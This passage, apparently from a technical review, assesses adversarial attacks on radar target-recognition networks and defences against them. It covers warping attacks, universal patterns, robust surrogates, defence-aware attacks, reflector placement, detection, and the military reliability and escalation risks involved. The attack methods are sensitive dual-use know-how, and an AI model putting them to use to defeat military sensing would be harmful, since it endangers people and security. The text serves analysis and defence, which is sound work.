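| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after compression | Robust accuracy, before → after compression | Time per image, GPU | Time per image, FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% → 97.5% | 75.7% → 73.8% | 2.82 ms | 0.44 ms |
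| AlexNet | 92.3% → 92.4% | 75.4% → 73.1% | 1.08 ms | 0.22 ms |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% → 94.1% | 83.8% → 82.5% | 0.95 ms | 0.29 ms |

A version of Attn-CNN compressed for speed took 3.33 ms per image on a smaller board, comparable to chips made for space, and kept a robust accuracy of 70.8%. Speed is therefore not a major obstacle to using robust networks on board.

The loss of clean accuracy is less clear, because the main comparisons include only adversarially trained networks. The ordinary networks in the 2022 universal-attack study, including AlexNet, reached at least 96.3% on MSTAR. ARMOR's AlexNet may therefore have lost about four points or more, though the two studies trained their networks differently. Attn-CNN reached 97.6%, so any loss was small.

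PGD fooled the compressed networks on roughly 12% to 24% of the images they classified correctly when clean (calculated here). If PGD came close to finding the most harmful change for each image, a universal pattern with the same budget, 8/255, should do no better. The best universal pattern of 2022 fooled undefended networks on 36.8% of images at this budget, so the training probably helps against universal patterns. Most universal results on radar use twice the budget, 16/255, which these figures don't cover.

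### Defences against warped images

Attackers can also change an image in ways that a per-pixel budget doesn't describe. SRAW, a January 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University, warps the image instead of adding a pattern. It lays a 3 × 3 grid over the chip and places a control point in the centre of each cell. Gradient steps shift the nine points to raise the network's loss, and a smooth interpolation moves the pixels between them. The attack allows only a small shift at the central point, which sits on the vehicle, and larger shifts at the eight outer points, because people notice changes to the background less and networks often rely on the background.

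Zhang and colleagues tested SRAW and eight other attacks on a ResNet trained on MSTAR, first with no defence and then with each of three defences. These were adversarial training with PGD; randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote; and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail before classification. The table shows the success rates of six of the nine attacks.

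| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 64.5% | 45.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 74.9% | 49.9% | 71.3% | 43.1% |
| PGD | 79.1% | 48.3% | 77.0% | 46.2% |
| DeCoWa (varies the image by warping it) | 76.5% | 43.6% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| BSR (varies the image by other transformations) | 73.1% | 48.9% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
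| SRAW | 81.7% | 63.0% | 79.7% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training was the only defence that weakened every attack substantially, and it was least effective against SRAW. A warp can move a bright point by a pixel or more, which changes the affected pixels far more than a small ε allows. JPEG compression worked well against PGD, whose perturbations presumably contain much fine detail, but it left the smooth warp almost unaffected.

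In the paper's own results, the success rates of three attacks, DeCoWa, BSR and LoRa-PGD, rose slightly under randomised smoothing, although the paper states that the defences weakened all the attacks.

All nine attacks fit their changes to each image, so the table doesn't measure resistance to universal patterns or show how much JPEG compression would weaken them. In the 2022 study, Gaussian and median filters, which also remove fine detail, lowered the success of universal patterns by less than nine points. The paper doesn't report whether the attacks took the defences into account, or how accurate the defended network was on unaltered images.

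PGD's success rate of 48.3% after adversarial training is much higher than the 12% to 24% calculated from ARMOR. Differences in networks, attack settings and training could all contribute, so it is hard to predict how well a network will resist attacks just from knowing that it was adversarially trained.

A defender can widen adversarial training beyond pixel noise. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* describes training with simulated scatterers instead. A network trained on images with three added scatterers also resisted attacks that used other numbers of them. This method looks more relevant to defending against corner reflectors than PGD training does, but the attacker in these tests used the same scattering model as the defender.

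### Smoothing with noise and with synthetic views

Randomised smoothing replaces the network's answer f(x) with

h(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + z) = c )

where z is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Its attraction is a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small perturbation can change the vote. In exchange, the network has to recognise vehicles through the noise.

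Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, found that a radar network couldn't do this. They propose instead that a generative model redraw the vehicle as the radar might see it from other, randomly chosen angles. The network classifies each synthetic view, and a majority vote determines the label. The table shows accuracy on a subset of MSTAR.

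| Attack | No defence | Noise, σ = 0.002 | Noise, σ = 0.02 | Ten synthetic views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 20.0% | 94.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 20.4% | 95.5% |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 94.2% |
| Three added scatterers | 30.5% | 27.6% | 16.2% | 85.6% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weaker noise is half a grey level and the stronger about five. The weaker noise was too faint to stop the larger PGD attack, and the stronger left the network only twice as accurate as guessing. A network trained on noisy images might have done better.

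The synthetic views look far more promising, but the PGD test was easy because its largest budget was 1.3 grey levels, about a twelfth of the 16 common in universal attacks on radar. The 9-point gain in clean accuracy from faint noise is also hard to explain, and several percentages can't come from the stated 500 images, so small differences deserve little weight.

A universal pattern could also mislead the generative model. If the model mistook a howitzer for a T-72, all ten views might show a T-72, and the vote would produce the wrong label. Brignac and colleagues leave attacks designed against the whole defence to future work. The method is also slower, because it has to generate every view before classifying it.

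### Detecting attacked images

Instead of correcting the answer, a system can warn that it may be wrong. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, used Bayesian neural networks for this. Such a network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To classify an image, the software draws T sets of weights and obtains T lists of class probabilities, p₁ to p_T. It measures the disagreement between them as

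I = H( average of the pᵢ ) − average of the H( pᵢ )

where H is the entropy. If every draw gives a tank and a truck equal odds, I is zero, because the draws agree that the image is ambiguous. If half are certain of a tank and half of a truck, I is 0.69. A high value suggests that the image differs from the training data, and the system raises an alarm above a chosen threshold.

On MSTAR, the method detected 66% to 86% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 81% to 92% at a rate of 20%. These ranges cover three networks and attacks that added one to three scatterers.

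Those false-alarm rates are high for routine use. If 10 of 1,000 images were attacked, the system would raise seven to nine correct alarms and 99 false ones with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. The system also marks the pixels that most influenced the answer, which could help an analyst judge an alarm. These marks highlighted 69% to 94% of the added scatterers, but the method doesn't work for patterns spread over the whole image.

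Ye and colleagues didn't test their detector on universal patterns, which might escape it. In the photographs studied by Sun and colleagues, universal patterns made the deep layers behave as if the network were more certain. Entropy within a layer is different from disagreement between sets of weights, but if all the sampled sets respond to the pattern's strong features in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer. A detector that looks for unusually low entropy might work better against universal patterns.

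### When the defender knows the pattern

Reuse makes a universal pattern vulnerable in a way that image-specific perturbations are not. A defender who knows the pattern δ can check for it by multiplying each image by δ, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. In an attacked image, the pattern's contributions to the sum all have the same sign, while those of the background mostly cancel.

A known pattern is easy to detect by multiplying each pixel by the pattern's sign at that point and summing the results. Many tiny effects add up in this sum, which is also why the attack is strong. If the pattern changes all 7,744 pixels by ±16 grey levels, and the background varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 30, the pattern shifts the sum by 16 × √7,744 / 30 ≈ 47 standard deviations. Real backgrounds don't fit these assumptions so neatly, but the margin is large.

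The defender can then subtract δ. This restores the image except where the attack pushed a pixel below black or above white and the software clipped the value. Clipping could affect many pixels in radar chips because they contain dark shadows.

The defender might even recover an unknown pattern if the attacker uses it repeatedly. Averaging 100 attacked chips reduces random background variation of 30 grey levels to about 3, but leaves a fixed pattern of 16 grey levels unchanged. Comparing this average with an average of clean chips would reveal the pattern. The defender would need enough attacked chips with the pattern in the same position, and a way to identify them.

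An attacker can get around a defence that subtracts a known pattern by switching to another, since a network has many nearly unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a more general defence by Akhtar and colleagues, which trains one network to remove universal patterns and another to detect them. But this defence learns from example patterns, and an attacker who knows about it can look for patterns that it misses. Subtraction is even less promising against physical attacks, because the effect of an added echo depends on the phase of the echo it combines with.

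### Robust networks as surrogates

Adversarial training can also help the attacker. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. In the main experiment, they computed image-specific perturbations on four small designs and tested them on eight larger ones, using ImageNet photographs and ε = 16/255. The table shows the victim networks' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

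| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinarily trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinarily trained | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust target networks were most resistant to perturbations made on ordinary surrogate networks and least resistant to those made on robust surrogates. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so a perturbation that disturbs those features in one network also disturbs them in another. A defender who tests a robust network only with perturbations from ordinary surrogates could therefore greatly overestimate its resistance.

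The attacker can train a robust surrogate network without access to the defender's. In the radar scenario, that would mean adversarial training on simulated images. Nobody appears to have tested this on radar, and the photograph results don't cover universal patterns. Wan and colleagues found that the MSTAR networks hardest to fool made the best surrogates, which is consistent with the photograph results, but they didn't study adversarial training.

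### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose a defence g processes the image before the network f classifies it. An attack on the bare network looks for a δ that raises L( f(x + δ), y ). Testing that δ on the defended system shows only whether an old perturbation survives g. An attacker who knows about the defence would instead raise

L( f( g(x + δ) ), y )

If g uses random noise or random views, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws. If g rounds values, as JPEG compression does, its gradient is of little use, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation instead.

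Many defences have failed this kind of test. Awad and colleagues describe early defences that hid the network's gradients, which stopped standard attacks without making the network more robust. Shafahi and colleagues note the same problem for networks that clean the image first, at least with image-specific perturbations.

Diffusion models, which remove noise from an image step by step, took longer to break. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that general-purpose attacks failed against them because of unstable gradients, heavy memory use and randomness. It then presents an attack designed to overcome those obstacles, which broke the defence. Semantic smoothing also uses a diffusion model, so its high accuracy against ordinary attacks may not last.

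Adversarial training is easier to test fairly because it has no separate g and the attacker can compute gradients directly through the defended network. Shafahi and colleagues tested it this way with new universal patterns, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues with image-specific PGD.

A fully black-box attacker would know neither the defended network nor the exact settings of its defence. This secrecy helps the defender, but how much is unknown. The common defences are public, so an attacker could build several into the surrogate networks and search for one pattern that works against all of them.

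## What the results mean for the reliability of military sensing

A recognition system that sometimes makes mistakes can still be reliable if it takes several images of each vehicle and uses the most common answer. This works only if the errors are largely independent. A universal perturbation can cause the same error in every image, and in every system that runs the same network.

### Errors that coincide

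Suppose a radar takes five images of a vehicle and the software misreads each one with probability p = 0.1. If the errors are independent, a majority vote goes wrong only when at least three of the five answers are wrong:

10·p³(1 − p)² + 5·p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If a classifier errs on 10% of radar looks and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five looks errs about 0.9% of the time. If one pattern instead causes the same error in every look, the five answers are all right or all wrong together, and the vote errs 10% of the time, as often as a single look.

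Even partial dependence between looks makes the vote wrong more often. In a simple model, all five looks share one outcome with probability r and are independent otherwise. Each look is wrong 10% of the time, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two looks. The vote is then wrong with probability 0.1·r + 0.0086·(1 − r), which is 1.8% for r = 0.1 and 5.4% for r = 0.5.

An attack also raises the error rate of each look, and voting helps only while that rate is below one half. At 60%, five independent looks would produce a wrong majority 68% of the time. Looks at an attacked vehicle would hardly be independent, since the 2022 patterns tended to make a network misread either nearly all images of a vehicle type or almost none. The patterns also pushed images towards a few labels, so all five looks could give the same wrong label, such as "T-72". An operator might take that agreement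 as confirmation, whereas conflicting labels might raise suspicion.

Several networks of different designs could vote instead. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* gives figures for each vehicle type, which show that voting would have protected some vehicles but not others. Five of the eight networks misread all 100 images of the 2S1 howitzer, so the majority would have been wrong every time. Only DenseNet121 failed badly on the T-72, and the majority would have been right on every image. However, all eight networks had trained on the same images, and three of the five that failed on the howitzer also make many errors under plain noise.

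Ordinary errors can coincide too. A network trained without images of vehicles among trees may misclassify them on every pass over a wood. But its owner can discover that weakness through testing and rely on other sources there. An attacker can choose when and where the failure happens, for example on the night an armoured column moves.

### Fleets that share a model

If 100 drones each misread a certain vehicle 10% of the time and their errors are independent, about ten drones are wrong on a typical occasion, and the chance that 30 or more are wrong is below one in a million. If a shared cause makes them all err together, there is a 10% chance that all 100 are wrong. The average is ten errors in both cases, so a test that reports only average accuracy would give the same result for both fleets.

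The drones can have this problem even if their networks differ. Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled images, and fine-tune it for a particular task. *SARATR-X* (2024) presents one for radar, and its developers released the model and its training images. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) instead fine-tunes DINOv2, a public model for ordinary images, on radar data and reports that the resulting models significantly outperform SARATR-X.

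If many recognition systems are fine-tuned from the same public model, they may share its weaknesses even when they recognise different vehicles. An attacker could also download that model and use it as a surrogate for designing perturbations. Fine-tuning changes the network, though, and might make those perturbations transfer less well. No published study appears to have tested this for radar.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, consider how an owner could test for such shared weaknesses. Trying every attack from every possible surrogate is infeasible, so they propose choosing a few surrogates by their similarity to the network under test. Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

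CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

K records how similar the first network's internal activations are for each pair of test images, and L does the same for the second network. HSIC measures how strongly K and L depend on each other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel suggest using at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 and one that scores below about 0.35, so that the test covers different kinds of weakness.

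This proposal has no experiments behind it, and the radar results give a reason for caution. Wan and colleagues found that perturbations from VGG16 fooled AlexNet far more often than perturbations from AlexNet fooled VGG16. CKA can't predict that difference because it gives the same score in both directions. An owner would do better to measure transfer directly from a varied set of surrogates, using CKA to help choose them.

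### From MSTAR to fielded systems

All these concerns rest on attack results that come largely from MSTAR. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) says the dataset's major deficiencies include correlated backgrounds and the fact that researchers know all the test images in advance, so they can tune their methods to them. Researchers can tune attacks in the same way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of the public MSTAR images come from one location. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on these images.

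ATRNet-STAR contains 194,324 images. A drone recorded them in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil, at depression angles from 15° to 60°. The table shows how often four networks named the right type, first when training and testing conditions were similar, then when one condition differed. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Test condition | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
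|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 88.8% | 90.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| New, more complex scenes | 21.6% | 16.1% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Steeper depression angles | 33.2% | 33.9% | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| New aspect angles | 15.7% | 14.9% | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Another frequency band | 78.8% | 83.1% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Other polarisations of the radar wave | 72.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

A new scene therefore does more harm here than the average universal pattern did on MSTAR. The test is severe, however, because the networks trained on about 20,000 images from the two simplest scenes, compared with 68,000 images from all five scenes in the first row. An armed force with its own varied images should do better.

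This instability may or may not help the attacker. A small perturbation is enough to change a low-confidence classification, but one computed for grass may have little effect in a factory yard, which the attacker's simulator may not reproduce. If a network already misclassifies four out of five vehicles, an attack can't reduce its accuracy much further, and its owner has little reason to trust it.

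No published study appears to have attacked SARATR-X or a network trained on the newer ATRNet-STAR data. Zhang and colleagues aimed their SRAW warping attack at newer designs such as vision transformers, but still used MSTAR. Su and colleagues also used MiniSAR, which Zhou and colleagues list as 20 large images from 2005.

MSTAR's ten narrow classes make attacks look more harmful than they may be in practice. The fooling ratio counts every wrong label, but a commander who only needs to know that a vehicle is a tank loses little when a T-72 is labeled a T-62. But a system that distinguishes hundreds of types has more pairs of similar types to confuse, which helps the attacker whenever the exact type matters.

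In most studies, the vehicles sit in the exact centre of the image, which also helps the attacker. ATRNet-STAR shifts them at random. The British company QinetiQ recorded radar images of the same military vehicles in 2001, and the vehicles are not centred in those either. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* describes the QinetiQ images as more realistic than MSTAR. Off-centre vehicles should help the defender against patterns with a fixed position, although an attacker can train a pattern with random shifts.

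A fielded system must also detect a vehicle before it can classify it. Many detectors use a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) test, which marks spots much brighter than their surroundings. The test isn't a neural network, so a pattern computed on a classifier isn't designed to defeat it. The test would probably still find the vehicle, and extra reflectors might make it more conspicuous.

Detection therefore helps the defender, especially if an analyst looks at every vehicle the system finds. It helps less if the system uses a neural detector, which gives the attacker a second network to mislead. If the detector misses a vehicle, the classifier never processes it and the analyst may never see it.

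The defender gains most from a second kind of sensor. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the US research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend combining data from different sensors, sampling rates and resolutions. Suppose a pattern makes the radar wrong 60% of the time, while a camera is independently wrong 10% of the time. If the system accepts a label only when both sensors agree, it accepts a wrong label in at most 6% of cases.

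However, the two sensors would then disagree in at least 58% of cases, and someone would have to resolve each disagreement, so the attack would still delay the defender. The camera is also useless in thick cloud, when an armed force most needs radar.

Human review also helps the defender, but less than it does with photographs, because analysts may not see a faint pattern in a radar image. They can still use information that the classifier lacks, such as other traffic on the road or other intelligence about the unit. This advantage shrinks if they have only seconds per image or have become used to accepting the software's labels after long experience of its accuracy.

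### Military use and testing

Armed forces publish little about the accuracy of their recognition systems. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the US Army's C5ISR Center has tested "aided target recognition" software for drones with an operational unit. The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It trains the software on images from varied environments so it can spot hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions.

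This kind of training addresses the weakness that ATRNet-STAR exposed, but it may not protect against a pattern computed to cause errors, because natural variation would hardly ever produce such a pattern by chance. The report also concerns imagery in general, not radar in particular.

According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. The same article describes an error that involved no known attack. An AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial vessel was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded it. Combining sources protects against an adversarial pattern in one sensor's data only if each source is checked against the others. If the software merges them into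 a single confident answer, an error in one can be harder to spot.

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defences against deliberate attacks and public tools for testing those defences. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems to find their weaknesses. Such a team could run the flight trial with corner reflectors that the open literature lacks, but its results might well stay secret.

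The main US rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version calls for realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. On a plain reading, that includes adversarial patterns, but the directive applies to weapons, so it may not cover software that only helps analysts search imagery. In Europe, Cox and Bunzel cite the EU's AI Act as a law that requires organisations to ensure robustness, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

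A useful test would have to check whether errors happen together. Testers could apply the same pattern to many vehicles, passes and copies of a system, and report how often the failures coincide. They would also need to repeat the trials without the pattern, and with ordinary noise of equal strength, because a network can fail in a new scene without any attack.

### Trust, attribution and escalation

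RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* examines what such attacks could mean for relations between states. RAND Europe carried out the study for the UK Foreign Office and published it on 29 September 2026. It covers military AI as a whole, not radar recognition specifically. The findings in the project summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, are judgements about what could happen, based on five scenarios.

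A country's defence loses credibility if allies and adversaries believe that its AI systems are vulnerable, whether or not the belief is correct. Published fooling ratios could encourage that belief. A figure such as 64.6% sounds alarming to anyone who doesn't know that it comes from digital changes to MSTAR images. Secrecy about real test results makes it harder for a government to show that its own systems do better.

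RAND also warns that states may be unable to distinguish an attack from an ordinary malfunction. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* makes the same point about increasingly complex military systems. ATRNet-STAR shows how serious this problem could be for radar. If a network that scored 96% suddenly misidentifies four vehicles in five, the cause could be an attack or a move from open ground to a factory. If it was a digital attack, averaging stored images might reveal it.

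Some attack methods would make the attacker harder to identify than others. An attacker can prepare a fully black-box pattern without stealing the victim's model or data, so the preparation leaves few traces on the victim's side. Inserting the pattern into finished images does require access to the processing chain, and investigators could look for signs of that. Reflectors on a vehicle point to whoever operates it. RAND is concerned that non-state groups could obtain adversarial AI, which would complicate attribution further. This concern applies more to the software than to a transmitter that must synchronize its replies with a military radar.

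Wrong labels could also raise tension. In the 2022 study, the patterns pushed images towards "BMP-2" and "T-72" on most networks, so a report could list a convoy of trucks as armour. That wouldn't help an attacker hide tanks, but in a crisis the other side might take the apparent armour as preparation for an assault. The effect depends on the network, and an untargeted attacker can't know in advance which wrong labels will be most common.

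RAND's recommendations include fallback options for when a system fails, reviews after serious incidents and communication channels with adversaries. The summary also warns that conventional and nuclear command systems are entangled, so an attack on conventional systems could accidentally reach nuclear ones. A misread radar image would have consequences on that scale only if several other safeguards also failed. A second sensor or an analyst who questions the result could stop the error much earlier.

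### Painted vehicles in Ukraine

The closest comparison from a current war involves cameras rather than radar. In June 2026, RFE/RL reported that Russian forces had painted vivid stripes on military vehicles in occupied Ukraine, apparently to confuse the recognition software of Ukrainian drones. The drones were attacking trucks and other logistics vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. Nobody has published measurements of whether the stripes work.

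Two specialists told RFE/RL that patterns painted on Russian vehicles might confuse the software drones use to recognize targets. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that patterns missing from a drone's training data would affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images the classifier learned from. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because the other side could retrain its software on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint. RFE/RL had already seen a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

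Like a universal perturbation, such paint requires no knowledge of the image the drone will take. But the stripes are large and obvious, and there is no sign that anyone computed them on a surrogate network. Humphreys noted that a person easily sees through the disguise, and a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that a human always authorises strikes. An analyst would have a harder time seeing through a disguise in a radar image.

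Retraining a recognition model to resist a deception would probably take longer for radar than for cameras. A drone operator can photograph trucks painted with deceptive stripes every day, but measuring radar images of military vehicles from all sides is expensive, and simulated images differ from measured ones. A radar deception that worked could therefore stay useful for longer than painted stripes, although its user would also find it harder to check that it worked.

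### A hidden weakness or a minor one

RAND researchers who studied the operational feasibility of adversarial attacks in 2022 concluded that the attacks pose less risk to US defence systems than academic papers imply. They examined attacks meant to hide objects from AI. Many required too much knowledge of the target system or had no practical way of reaching it, and established methods of hiding objects were often cheaper and more effective.

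Adversarial perturbations may not be the most practical way to defeat radar target recognition. Jamming can blank out part of an image without any knowledge of the recognition network. A decoy can draw attention or fire to an empty field whether software or an analyst reads the image. Anyone who can alter the opponent's image files could erase a vehicle from them instead of adding a perturbation. No one has publicly demonstrated an adversarial attack on a real radar in flight.

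Zhang and colleagues' conclusion concerns hidden objects, but most radar attacks change the label of an object that the system has already found. Their study also predates the recent work on reflectors. For an attacker, jamming has the disadvantage that the defender usually notices something is wrong. An operator who sees a jammed image can wait or use another sensor, but has no reason to do so when the image is clear and the label is plausible.

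The Atlantic Council report falls between the two views. It argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, but that interference has greater consequences once forces depend on these systems. That fits universal perturbations fairly well. Deceiving radar is an old practice, but one successful deception could now work on every copy of a network at once.

Old and new methods may also overlap more than RAND's comparison suggests. Corner reflectors already serve as radar decoys. In simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, four reflectors in an optimised arrangement fooled a network far more often than four placed at random. If even part of that difference held in the field, an army that already owned reflectors could make them more effective against such networks, using only some computing time to find a better arrangement.

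Conventional deception currently looks like a greater danger than universal perturbations to a system with several sensors and analysts who check its findings. Universal perturbations become a relatively greater concern for a large fleet that runs one network, relies on radar alone and acts on labels without further checks. RAND's 2022 study recommends estimating what an attack would cost the adversary. For radar, that would mean comparing an optimised set of reflectors with ordinary decoys and jamming of the same cost, against the same recognition system. No such comparison appears to have been published.
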